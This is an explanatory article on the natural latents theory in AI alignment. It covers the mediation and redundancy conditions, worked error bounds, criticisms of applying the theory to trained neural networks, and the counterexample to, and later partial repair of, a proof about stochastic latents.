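# Natural latents and trained neural networks: criticisms of the gap between the theory and real models

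## What is a natural latent, and what would it say about a neural network?

Natural latents are a piece of probability theory about shared concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), developed them to work out when a concept in one mind must also be present in another that predicts the same world equally well. The minds may be two people, a person and a neural network, or two networks. Their answer is a pair of conditions on the concept. If a concept meets both, then provably any other mind in a fairly broad class holds the same information somewhere in its model of the world.

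Two models can agree on everything anyone could observe and still have quite different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this point famous about theories. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from Quine's problem and contrasts it with the way minds seem to converge anyway. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and neural networks contain a good deal of structure that people can interpret. The paper's theorems supply a guarantee of convergence, which had been missing. Whether that guarantee applies to real, trained networks is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without the mathematics, which is short.

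### Measuring information in bits

A box of gas is equally likely to be hot or cold. The entropy of its temperature T, H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), is the average uncertainty about T. For two equally likely values, the entropy is 1 bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer.

If a thermometer gives the right answer nine times out of ten, the uncertainty about the temperature T that remains after seeing the reading R is H(T|R) = 0.47 bits. The reading therefore removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty. This reduction is the mutual information, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R). It is symmetric, so the temperature also gives 0.53 bits about the reading, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

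KL divergence measures how many extra bits a code uses, on average, when it is designed for the wrong probabilities. Suppose an engineer keeps a compressed log of the box, believing that it is hot nine times in ten. An ideal code for that belief uses about 0.15 bits for each "hot" and 3.32 bits for each "cold". But the box is really hot half the time, so the log uses an average of 1.74 bits per entry, when an ideal code would use 1. The extra 0.74 bits are the KL divergence between the true distribution and the believed one. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Mutual information is the special case where the extra bits come from describing two variables with a code that treats them as unrelated.

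### Mediation and redundancy in a box of gas

In a more realistic box, let X1 be the position and velocity of every molecule in one small chunk of the gas, and let X2 be the same for another chunk some way off. X1 and X2 are the observables, which both agents make predictions about. A latent, usually written Λ, is a variable in an agent's model that the agent does not observe directly and that helps explain the observables. Temperature is the obvious candidate here.

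Mediation is the condition that the observables are independent of one another once the latent is known:

P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ]

Given the temperature, the left chunk provides no further information about the molecules in the right chunk. When the condition holds only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell measure the error as a KL divergence, which here equals I(X1;X2|Λ), the information the chunks still share given the latent.

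Redundancy is the condition that each observable alone is enough to recover the latent. There must be a function f1 with Λ = f1(X1), and another function f2 with Λ = f2(X2). The error is the leftover entropy, H(Λ|X1) or H(Λ|X2), which is zero in the exact case. Any decent-sized chunk of gas gives the temperature of the whole, so temperature passes. (An older and looser version asks only that each observable give the same probability distribution over the latent. The 2025 theorems use the strict, deterministic one.)

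A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both conditions, exactly or to within a stated error.

In a toy version, each chunk has only eight possible arrangements, four that occur when the gas is hot and four that occur when it is cold. At a given temperature, each chunk is in one of its four arrangements at random. Each chunk's state then carries 3 bits. One is the temperature, which both chunks share, and the other two are detail private to that chunk. Temperature mediates between the chunks with no error, and either chunk determines it with no error.

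Other candidates meet only one of the two conditions. The complete state of the left chunk mediates, since anyone who knows X1 has nothing more to learn from X1. But it is not redundant, because the right chunk leaves 2 of its 3 bits unknown. A constant, such as the number seven, is trivially redundant but carries no information, so it does not mediate. A companion essay, *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), says that a natural latent summarises "all and only" the information that the parts share. Mediation ensures that the latent includes all of this information, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else.

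Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), a yearly research update, explains why a real gas behaves this way. Each collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. Soon the observer can predict only the conserved quantities, such as total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. This is true for a superintelligent observer as well as a human one, which is why the gas appeals as an example to people who hope that different minds must share concepts.

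It is also a rather favourable example. Neighbouring chunks affect each other in ways that temperature doesn't capture, so the observables have to be far enough apart. A latent is also natural only over particular observables. If two pistons of gas at different temperatures push against each other, near equilibrium the pressure alone is natural across the pair, while within either piston the natural latent is temperature, pressure and density together.

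Sometimes no natural latent exists. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but a single flip doesn't reveal it. A flip is only one bit, so any informative latent recoverable from the first flip would have to be equivalent to that flip, which the other two don't reveal. If the coin is flipped a thousand times and each half of the sequence is treated as a single observable, the bias becomes an approximate natural latent, because 500 flips are enough to estimate it fairly well. For two observables, Wentworth and Lorell's exact condition is that a natural latent exists if and only if some quantity f1(X1) always equals some quantity f2(X2), and the observables are independent given that common value.

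The idea of natural latents grew out of Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), which concerns information passed through a long chain of layers, as in the children's game. In the long run, each piece of information is either conserved almost perfectly or lost, and only quantities that stay equal from one layer to the next can carry what survives. The surviving information is redundant, because it can be read from every layer. Natural latents keep this redundancy condition, add mediation, and replace the endless chain with as few as two variables.

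### The two theorems

Wentworth and Lorell call their first theorem "Mediator Determines Redund", a redund being their word for any latent that satisfies redundancy. In its exact form:

*Let X1, ..., Xn be independent given Λ, and let Λ′ be a function of each Xj alone. Then Λ′ is a function of Λ.*

Intuitively, Λ must account for everything X1 and X2 have in common, because they have nothing in common once Λ is held fixed. Λ′ is something they have in common, so anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′.

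The exact case also has a short proof. Given any value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. But both equal Λ′, so they always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies; two fair coin tosses, for example, disagree half the time. So Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ, which makes it a function of Λ. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion, with an error that depends on the errors in the conditions and, unfortunately, on the number of variables.

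It follows that a natural latent is a function of every other mediator, which makes it the smallest mediator, and that every other redund is a function of it, which makes it the largest redund. Two natural latents over the same observables must therefore be functions of each other, so they carry the same information even if their labels differ.

The second theorem, "Guaranteed Translatability", brings in two agents. Alice and Bob are Bayesian, meaning that each holds a full set of probabilities about the world and reasons from them. Again in the exact form:

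*Let Alice's and Bob's models give the same probabilities for X1 and X2, and let X1 and X2 be independent given Alice's latent in her model and given Bob's latent in his. Then Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent over X1 and X2.*

The "if" half follows from applying the first theorem to Bob's mediator. For the "only if" half, X1 and X2 are each mediators, so Bob could use either one as his latent. Alice's guarantee has to hold in both cases, so her latent must be redundant, meaning it is a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone.

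It is guaranteed only that Alice's concept can be computed from Bob's latent, not the reverse, since Bob's latent may contain much more information. A latent that isn't natural may still translate well into a particular Bob's model, but Alice can't count on that in advance.

### Putting a network in Bob's place

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a network computes internally for a given input are its activations. A layer with a thousand activations defines a point in a thousand-dimensional space that moves as the input changes.

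A feature is a direction in that space, or some other part of the activations, that researchers take to stand for one concept. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks), gives an example in *the world inside neural networks*. For images of a car on a hill, the activations lay along a curve, and nearby points on the curve corresponded to nearby positions of the car. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. Features rarely correspond to single neurons. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues describe ample evidence for superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

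Goodfire's test shows that changing the curve changes the car, but not that the curve carries exactly the same information as the human concept "position of the car". Natural latents are supposed to support that stronger claim. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) illustrates how with a die. Alice thinks of a run of numbers as rolls of one biased die. Bob is a large neural network with messy internals that has learned to predict the same numbers. If the observables are the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, the bias is an approximate natural latent for Alice. If an interpretability researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the two batches, those activations must encode the bias, perhaps among other things. If the researcher finds activations that can be estimated from either batch alone, the bias must contain all the information in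 them, though they might hold less than the bias does (only the rate of ones and twos, for example). Activations that meet both conditions carry the same information as Alice's bias, up to the approximation errors.

In the gas example, suppose a network receives the state of the left chunk and outputs exactly correct probabilities for the state of the right chunk. If all the computation passes through a given layer, the output depends on the left chunk only through that layer's activations. Once those activations are known, the left chunk provides no further information about the right one, so the layer mediates between the two chunks. By the first theorem, the temperature is a function of the layer's activations, and we can conclude this without looking inside the network.

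But the argument works for every such layer, including one that merely copies its input. Half of the redundancy condition already requires the temperature to be a function of the whole left chunk. The result is more interesting when the layer is narrow. In the toy gas with eight arrangements, a layer that can pass on only one bit has room only for the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited bandwidth will generally tend to represent natural latents at intermediate stages, but they offer this as an intuition and have not proved it.

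### What the argument assumes

To go from the theorems to a claim about a feature in a trained network, one needs all of the following.

1. The person and the network divide the world into the same observables. For the gas this means two well-separated chunks. For a photograph or a paragraph of text, someone has to choose.
2. They assign the same probabilities to those observables. They are free to disagree about everything else.
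3. Both latents mediate. The observables must be independent given the human concept, and also given whatever part of the network plays Bob's latent.
4. The errors in these conditions are small enough that the bound on the conclusion still tells anyone something.
5. The latent can be read from the activations. The theorems are about random variables in a probabilistic model, and a network is a large collection of weights. Somebody has to say which of its numbers are the latent.

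Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume the shared division, the shared predictions and mediation, and their theorems allow for approximation. The need to read the latent from activations arises only when the theory is applied. The die example largely skips this step because the researcher has already found the right activations.

The objection is that these premises are mostly unproven for real networks, some are doubtful, and the theorems don't establish them. Its best-known source is *Natural Abstractions*, a long review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) of Wentworth's wider research programme on concepts that many kinds of mind would share. The review pointed out that the results concern how much information one variable holds about another and leave out how a system represents that information, which affects whether anyone can use it. All the definitions depended on a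 prior choice of variables, with no theory of how to choose them. The theorems often described infinite limits, while the concepts people care about apply at finite distances. No theorem showed that a learning system would end up with the abstractions in question. There had also been no major empirical test almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis.

Chan, Lang and Jenner were writing about earlier theorems, two and a half years before those of September 2025. The complaint about infinite limits mostly no longer applies, because the newer theorems need only two variables and allow for error. But Wentworth more or less agrees with the critics about representation. He writes in *The Plan* that the natural latents machinery covers what information needs to be passed around, but covers much less about how to represent it. He considers it a wide-open question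 how structure in the environment comes to be represented inside a network.

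## How do the error bounds behave when there are many variables?

Real concepts meet the two conditions only approximately, so the approximate version of the first theorem is the one that applies to networks. It is useful only if the errors add up to less than the information in the concept itself. The errors are easy to add up for two observables, and the result is fairly encouraging, but for thousands of observables, such as the patches of an image, the result depends a good deal on how one sets up the problem.

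### The bound for two observables

Suppose Λ is a latent that roughly mediates between X1 and X2, perhaps some part of a network, and Λ′ is a human concept that one can roughly recover from either observable. Write m for the mediation error, I(X1;X2|Λ), and r1 and r2 for the redundancy errors, H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2). The theorem limits how much of the concept remains unknown to someone who has Λ:

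H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ m + r1 + r2

Wentworth and Lorell prove this by manipulating diagrams. A comment on their paper, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, gives a quicker proof using ordinary information theory. It needs only two facts: extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, and the total information from two sources is what the first gives plus what the second adds to it.

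1. Given Λ, divide the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1).
2. The part that would remain is at most r1, because someone who knows both Λ and X1 is at least as well informed as someone who knows only X1.
3. For the part that X1 would remove, put X2 alongside Λ′. The pair gives at least as much information about X1 as Λ′ does alone, so I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X2,Λ′;X1|Λ).
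4. Split the pair's information in two: I(X2,Λ′;X1|Λ) = I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2). The term I(X2;X1|Λ) is just m.
5. The remaining term can't be larger than the uncertainty about Λ′ that there is to remove, which is H(Λ′|Λ,X2), and that is at most r2.

The pieces add up to m + r1 + r2. When all three errors are zero, the concept is an exact function of Λ, as in the exact theorem.

No proof can reduce the mediation term in general. Let X1 and X2 be two copies of the same fair coin toss, let Λ′ be its result, and let Λ be a constant. Then m is 1 bit, both redundancy errors are zero, and knowing Λ leaves the full bit of Λ′ unknown.

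### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

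The flips are independent given the bias, so m = 0. The first batch determines its own median, so r1 = 0. The second batch nearly determines that median too, unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the uncertainty is concentrated in a band around one half that holds about 6 per cent of the possible biases. Inside the band, the first batch's median is nearly as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty. The error should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives r2 = 0.058.

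Wentworth and Lorell's general formula uses a single value for both redundancy errors and counts it twice, which gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. Keeping r1 and r2 separate, as in the proof above, gives a bound of 0.058 bits. This is fairly close to the true value of H(Λ′|Λ), which is about 0.041 bits when calculated directly.

For a yes-or-no concept, the error rate of the best guess is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. If that uncertainty is at most 0.12 bits, someone who knows the bias can guess Carol's median with an error rate of at most 6 per cent. The actual rate is about 1.3 per cent.

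The width of the troublesome band is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips in each batch, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many flips per batch.

### A small average can hide a rare concept

For Carol's median, 0.12 bits is small because the median carries a full bit. But H(Λ′|Λ) is an average over all possible outcomes, and so are the errors that go into it.

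Take the concept "there is a fox in this photograph", and suppose it is true of one photograph in 1,000. Its entropy is

0.001 × log₂(1000) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits

A network that had learned nothing about foxes would leave all 0.011 bits unknown. That is about a tenth of what a 0.12-bit bound allows, so every network satisfies the bound, and it gives no information about whether this one has the concept. The corresponding limit on the error rate, 6 per cent, is uninformative for the same reason, since always answering "no fox" is wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time.

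A bound of 0.12 bits is uninformative for any yes-or-no concept that is true in fewer than about one case in 60. Showing that a network has at least nine tenths of the information about foxes would require the three errors to total less than about 0.0011 bits.

One could test on a special collection in which half the photographs contain foxes. The concept would then carry a full bit, so an error of 0.12 bits would be fairly small. But the errors would also change, because each fox photograph would count 500 times as heavily as before. A failure of mediation or redundancy that occurs mainly in fox photographs, and barely affected the ordinary average, could become large. The person and the network would also have to agree in their predictions about the special collection, and good average agreement on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee that.

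### How the mediation error adds up

With n observables, the mediation error is the KL divergence between their joint distribution given Λ and the distribution they would have if they were independent given Λ. The chain rule, which Wentworth and Lorell use throughout their proofs, splits this divergence into one term for each new observable:

I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(X3;X1,X2|Λ) + ... + I(Xn;X1,...,Xn−1|Λ)

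Each term is the information that one observable still shares with all those before it. None can be negative, so nothing cancels. (In *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, the same total goes by its standard name, conditional total correlation.)

In an invented example, an image is divided into 10,000 patches, and each patch after the first shares 0.001 bits with the earlier ones beyond what the concept explains. This dependence is very weak, about the same as between two fair coins that agree 51.9 per cent of the time. But the total is 9,999 × 0.001, or about 10 bits, which is enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities and is more than most single concepts contain. A yes-or-no concept contains at most one bit, so if the error bound for it includes these 10 bits, the bound guarantees nothing.

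In *Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that set out the first theorems for n variables, Wentworth and Lorell called their error bound "somewhat unimpressive, since it scales with the system size". In the 2025 paper, they describe the bound for 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias as quite poor.

Whether the growth is unavoidable depends on the definition of redundancy, which has changed. In Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 draft, a latent was redundant if dropping any single observable lost no information about the latent. For the die, this means that 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as 1,000. Under this looser condition, a better proof wouldn't remove the growth.

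For example, if we toss 999 fair coins and then place a thousandth so that the total number of heads is even, any 999 of the coins determine the remaining one. The complete sequence therefore meets the looser redundancy condition with no error. If the mediator is a constant, the mediation error is 1 bit, which comes entirely from the last coin because the first 999 are independent. But the constant leaves the whole sequence unknown, so the error in the conclusion is 999 bits.

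The September 2025 version requires that each observable alone be enough to recover the latent, so the bound no longer has to grow with the number of variables. The quantity being bounded, H(Λ′|Λ), doesn't involve the observables. If each of 10,000 patches reveals the concept, one can therefore apply the two-variable bound to any two of them and ignore the rest. The mediation error for two patches is never larger than the error for all of them, because the chain-rule sum can start with the information those two share, and the remaining terms can only add to it. In the image above, the error for two patches would be 0.001 bits or less.

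So the 10 bits do no harm if a single patch is enough to identify the concept, but it usually isn't. One small patch of an image may reveal a bicycle's colour, which is Wentworth and Lorell's example, but it hardly shows whether the object is a bicycle. The die has the same problem, because one roll gives very little information about its bias. Under the September definition, the bias therefore isn't even approximately redundant over single rolls. The September paper still illustrates redundancy with 999 rolls out of 1,000, which fits the March definition.

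### Grouping the observables

Wentworth and Lorell deal with both problems by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, which reduces n to 2. The same remedy works for the coin of unknown bias.

The same five-step proof works if a group A of the variables replaces X1 and a separate group B replaces X2. The algebraic version in *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* already covers two disjoint groups. The groups don't have to include every variable, so one can leave out awkward variables that lie between them.

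Two groups are enough because the theorem needs only two independent routes to the same concept. A third group would give a third way to recover it, and with it one more condition to check. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which describes a way to construct a natural latent from scratch, makes a similar point: redundancy across two or three variables is all that one needs to match the latents of two agents. (The construction itself uses three, because its proof doesn't cover the case of two.)

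Grouping helps with mediation because the total error is exactly the sum of the dependence within A, the dependence within B, and the dependence between A and B, and only the last enters the two-group bound. In the example with 1,000 coins, two groups of 500 share one fact, which is whether the number of heads in the group is even. That fact can be recovered from either group. A constant latent leaves 1 bit of it unknown, which equals the mediation error, so the 999-bit problem no longer arises.

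How much grouping helps depends on how the patches are divided. Suppose that the 10,000 patches form a long strip and that, once the concept is known, each patch depends only on its neighbours. Cutting the strip in the middle leaves only one link between the two halves, so the mediation error falls from 10 bits to 0.001. But nearly all of the 10 bits remain if the odd-numbered patches go in one group and the even-numbered ones in the other, because every pair of neighbours is then split between the groups. A cut through a real image crosses many edges and textures rather than a single link. Leaving a gap between the groups would remove some of that local dependence, much as the chunks in the gas example had to be some distance apart.

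### What grouping costs

Bigger groups make it easier to recover a concept, but perhaps less so than one would expect. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* includes a test that shows how much. A hidden number comes from a standard bell curve, and 24 instruments measure it, each with random noise half as large as the spread of the number itself. (The latent here is probabilistic, because even all 24 readings don't fix its value exactly.) The redundancy error is the information about the hidden number that someone loses by having only some of the readings:

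| Readings kept | Information lost |
|---|---|
| 23 of 24 | 0.030 bits |
| 12 of 24 | 0.49 bits |
| 1 of 24 | 2.139 bits |

The figures for 23 readings and for one are from the test, and the figure for 12 follows from the same formula. Grouping into halves reduces the error from 2.139 bits to 0.49. Adding more instruments wouldn't reduce it much further, because doubling the number of readings always narrows the estimate by a factor of about √2, or half a bit, whether from 12 to 24 or from a million to two million. A six-sided die has five probabilities that are free to vary, so using half the rolls loses about 2.5 bits, however long the sequence.

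The die can still serve as an example, because a longer sequence contains more information about the exact bias, so a loss of 2.5 bits becomes a smaller share of that information. But for the error to be close to zero, the concept has to be coarser than the exact bias, so that half the data is nearly always enough to determine it. Carol's median is coarse in this way, and its error shrinks towards zero as the batches grow.

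Large groups of variables also share many things. The left and right halves of a photograph share the lighting, the weather, the camera, the time of year, the kind of place, and much else. A latent that mediates between them has to account for all of it, and whatever the latent leaves out counts towards m. These errors again add up, so if a latent leaves out twenty independent features that each account for 0.1 bits of what the halves share, m is 2 bits.

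This does less damage to some claims than to others. In the bound, only Λ has to mediate and only Λ′ has to be redundant. If Λ is a whole layer of a network, it may well hold the lighting, the weather and everything else, so m can be small, and a concept that shows up in both halves must then be somewhere in that layer. But an interpretability researcher usually wants to make a claim about one feature, a single direction or curve in the activations. A feature that carries just one concept can't account for everything two halves of a photograph share, so it won't mediate between them, and the bound gives no guarantee about it. (Whether one can deal with several shared concepts separately is a question about the choice of variables inside the network.)

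Enlarging the latent doesn't necessarily solve this either. *Daniel C's Shortform*, a series of short posts, reports a trade-off for the best latents of a given entropy: as the entropy goes up, the mediation error can only fall and the redundancy errors can only rise. For example, suppose the feature "it was overcast" is true half the time, the left half of a photograph always reveals it, and the right half gives the wrong answer one time in twenty. Leaving the feature out of the latent adds 0.71 bits to the mediation error, while including it adds 0.29 bits to the redundancy error for the right half. Including it is better, but either choice adds some error, and the next such feature adds more.

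Daniel C allows that one error can sometimes fall without the other rising. For example, if both halves always revealed the weather, the latent could include it without raising either error. The trade-off applies to features that the groups share imperfectly, and a photograph has many of those.

Finally, grouping the variables excludes some concepts altogether. If a small bicycle lies entirely in the left half of an image, the right half doesn't reveal it, so the bicycle isn't redundant over the two halves, however clearly it appears. Dividing the image through the bicycle might work, but that requires knowing where the bicycle is before choosing the variables.

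### The complaint about infinite limits

In 2023, a more basic objection than the size of the errors was that the theorems often described only infinite limits. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrated the problem in *Natural Abstractions* with a turning gear. The gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise completely obscures it in another galaxy, and it won't matter at the heat death of the universe. A theorem about what survives in the limit would therefore discard the gear's speed along with the jiggling of its atoms.

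Their proof of the telephone theorem, the earlier result about information passing through a long chain of layers, shows why the theorem relies on a limit. The information that later layers hold about the start of the chain cannot increase or fall below zero, so past some point almost nothing more is lost. But the theorem doesn't locate that point, and before it the surviving information need not consist of quantities that stay exactly equal from layer to layer.

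The limit of infinitely many layers can be a poor guide to what happens at a finite depth. If one bit passes down a chain in which each layer flips it with a probability of 1 per cent, all information about its original value is lost in the limit. But 0.56 bits of that information remain after ten layers, and 0.013 bits remain after a hundred.

Wentworth agreed with the criticism. He replied that finite approximations were clearly the right approach and that he had been working on them for the past couple of months. He said he had kept the earlier results informal partly because he didn't yet know how best to handle such approximations, and that the finite case had turned out to be harder than he expected at the time. By the end of that year, he and Lorell had published the first theorems about natural latents, and they described the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been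 missing.

The two-variable bound answers the complaint in its original form. For two patches of a gear a few inches apart, it gives a definite number of bits for any errors one can measure. It also works at every distance along the noisy chain. If the two observables are the starting bit and a later layer, and the latent is the starting bit, then the latent mediates perfectly and the redundancy error is 0.08 bits after one layer, 0.44 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred.

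Chan, Lang and Jenner also asked whether finite systems have clearly separate levels of abstraction or whether one level shades smoothly into the next. In the noisy chain the levels shade into each other, since the error grows gradually from layer to layer and there is no particular distance at which the bit stops being a shared concept. A real gas may have more clearly separate levels, because only the conserved quantities stay predictable for long. The theorems take the observables as given and don't describe how the errors change as the observables grow or move apart, so they can't settle whether a trained network is more like the chain or the gas. One of the review's three authors later still stood by its criticisms, but thought the disagreement with Wentworth had turned out to be less about the individual points than about how optimistic to be.

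## Can a probabilistic latent be replaced by an exact one?

The two-variable bound requires a strict latent, meaning one whose value each observable determines almost exactly. The test with 24 instruments used a looser kind, since even all the readings together left the hidden number uncertain. Looser latents are easier to find but have a weaker guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that whenever a good looser latent exists, there is also a strict one that is nearly as good. Their first proof failed in 2025. AI models produced a working proof in 2026, but its error bound is still too large to be of much use for a real network.

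### Two kinds of redundancy

Anyone who knows either observable can work out the value of a deterministic latent. For a stochastic latent, each observable only has to give the same probabilities for the value as both observables together:

P[Λ | X1, X2] = P[Λ | X1] = P[Λ | X2]

The deterministic error, H(Λ|X1), is the uncertainty about the latent that remains once X1 is known. The stochastic error, I(Λ;X2|X1), is the part of that uncertainty that also knowing X2 would remove, so it is never larger than the deterministic error.

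A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", gives the example of temperature, which affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. If both happen at about the same temperatures, someone who has observed either one learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the other. But neither observation reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic latent and not a deterministic one.

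Translation is guaranteed only for deterministic natural latents. In the toy gas, suppose Alice's latent is the temperature together with a private coin toss. Each chunk gives the same probabilities for this pair, and the pair mediates between the chunks, so it is an exact stochastic natural latent. Bob's latent determines the right probabilities for Alice's latent but leaves one bit of its value unknown, because nothing in his model can reveal her coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell based an earlier version of their paper on stochastic latents and later complained of an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout it. They had accepted the caveat because they worried that the deterministic definition would cover too few real cases.

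That worry applies to networks when the observables leave out part of the input. Suppose the observables are the left and right thirds of a photograph. An activation also depends on the middle third, so knowing the outer thirds is enough to predict it only to within some margin. Each extra binary digit of the activation that a researcher records then adds about one bit to H(Λ|X1), so the deterministic error grows without limit, while the stochastic error settles at a finite value. If the observables cover the entire input and the network adds no randomness of its own, the observables together determine every activation. The two errors are then equal, and the stochastic definition is no easier to meet than the deterministic one.

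Stochastic latents are also easier to look for in a dataset. If the candidate latent is a measured variable, the conditions require only that each of three variables mediates between the other two.

### The conjecture

When the stochastic conditions hold exactly, replacing the latent with its probability distribution given the observables produces a deterministic latent. Both observables give the same distribution, so the new latent is a function of each, and it also mediates between them. For Alice's pair, the distribution is either "hot, with heads and tails equally likely" or "cold, with heads and tails equally likely", so the new latent contains only the temperature and not the coin toss.

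The approximate case is much harder. In *$500 Bounty Problem* (April 2025), Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with small errors always implies a deterministic one with comparable errors. In one example from the discussion there, the observables nearly determine the latent's first bit, but its later bits are mostly random. Keeping only the first bit loses very little, and the conjecture is that something similar is always possible.

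Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on the problem and published a proof in August 2025. It relied on a theorem from their *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, published the same month. Take a latent Λ whose two stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε. Ignore its actual value, and draw a new value Λ′ from the probabilities that X2 alone gives:

P[X1, X2, Λ′ = λ] = P[X1, X2] · P[Λ = λ | X2]

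Someone who knows X2 can learn nothing more about Λ′ from X1, so one of the redundancy errors is now exactly zero. According to the theorem, the other is at most 9ε.

The argument for the 9 had three steps:

1. Replace Λ by a blank most of the time. Every error shrinks in the same proportion, so it is enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.
2. When two distributions are very close, the KL divergence between them behaves like the square of an ordinary distance.
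3. Three short steps, each of length at most √ε on this scale, connect the distributions that the theorem compares. The whole distance is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

### The counterexample

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake after about 20 hours of working through the proof, while trying to improve the bound. The approximation in the second step is accurate only if the ratio of each outcome's true probability to its believed probability is close to one. Blanking the latent makes both probabilities smaller but doesn't change their ratio. If an outcome's true probability is a thousand times the believed one, the approximation underestimates the divergence by more than two thirds, however small both probabilities become.

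Their first counterexample had a ratio above 10, while the theorem allowed at most 9. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it so that the ratio could be made arbitrarily large. Such cases involve extreme probabilities, some as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and both pairs of researchers at first thought the cases were numerical errors.

A simpler case shows the same failure. Two fire alarms both ring on a fraction p of nights. On another fraction p only the second rings, and on all other nights neither does. The latent is whether the first alarm rings. The first alarm determines the latent, so its redundancy error is 0. The second alarm rings on a fraction 2p of nights and leaves one bit unknown on each of them, so its redundancy error is 2p bits.

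Now resample from the second alarm. If it is silent, Λ′ is "no", and if it rings, a coin toss decides. On nights when only the second alarm rings, Λ′ is therefore "yes" half the time. But someone who knows only that the first alarm is silent gives "yes" a probability of about p/2. The true probability on such a night is 1/p times as large, so KL divergence charges about log₂(1/p) bits for each "yes". Averaged over all nights, the new error is about p × (½ log₂(1/p) + 0.22) bits. This is 2.6 times the old error when p is one in a thousand and 10.1 times when p is one in a trillion. Each further factor of a thousand adds about 2.5, so no fixed multiple is enough. (The theorem assumed that every outcome has some positive probability, but making the missing outcomes extremely rare instead of impossible barely changes these numbers.)

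The original errors don't reflect this problem because they average only over outcomes that originally occurred, and the latent was never "yes" on a night when only the second alarm rang. Resampling creates that combination, and the new error includes it.

While checking the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80 per cent sure it was a fatal flaw for a large part of their theory. The two theorems in their September paper still held, because they use deterministic latents from the start, but there was no longer any assurance that the strict definition left out nothing important.

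### The repair under a different measure of error

Lorell published a partial repair in October 2025, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(U, V) = ½ KL(U ‖ M) + ½ KL(V ‖ M), where M = ½(U + V)

Suppose a fair coin decides whether to draw a sample from U or from V. The divergence is the number of bits the sample gives about the coin, so it can't exceed one. Its square root satisfies the triangle inequality, so the three-step argument works without any approximation.

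Let ε1, ε2 and εmed be the original redundancy and mediation errors in this measure, and resample the latent from X1. The new error for X1 is zero, and the other two satisfy:

- new redundancy error for X2 ≤ (2√ε1 + √ε2)²
- new mediation error ≤ (2√ε1 + √εmed)²

A simpler but looser bound is that no new error exceeds 5(ε1 + ε2 + εmed). In the alarm example, resampling reduces the redundancy error from 0.62p to 0.56p for small p.

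Since no Jensen-Shannon error can exceed one bit, the simple bound is uninformative once the original errors add up to 0.2 bits. The sharper bounds stay informative for slightly larger errors, up to one ninth of a bit each if all three are equal.

Errors reach this size quickly when there are many variables. Suppose each half of an image has n black-or-white pixels and, given the latent, each pixel on the left matches its partner on the right 51.9 per cent of the time. This dependence is very weak, at 0.001 bits per pair, the same as between the image patches earlier.

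| Pairs of pixels | Mediation error, KL (bits) | Mediation error, Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Simple bound after resampling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.21 | over 1 (empty) |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.88 | over 1 (empty) |

With 1,000 pairs, the sharper mediation bound is still informative if redundancy is perfect, but a redundancy error of about 0.07 bits is enough to make it uninformative too. With 10,000 pairs, the divergence is close to its maximum, so it hardly changes if the dependence gets much worse. We can conclude from it only that a single image is usually enough to tell the two distributions apart.

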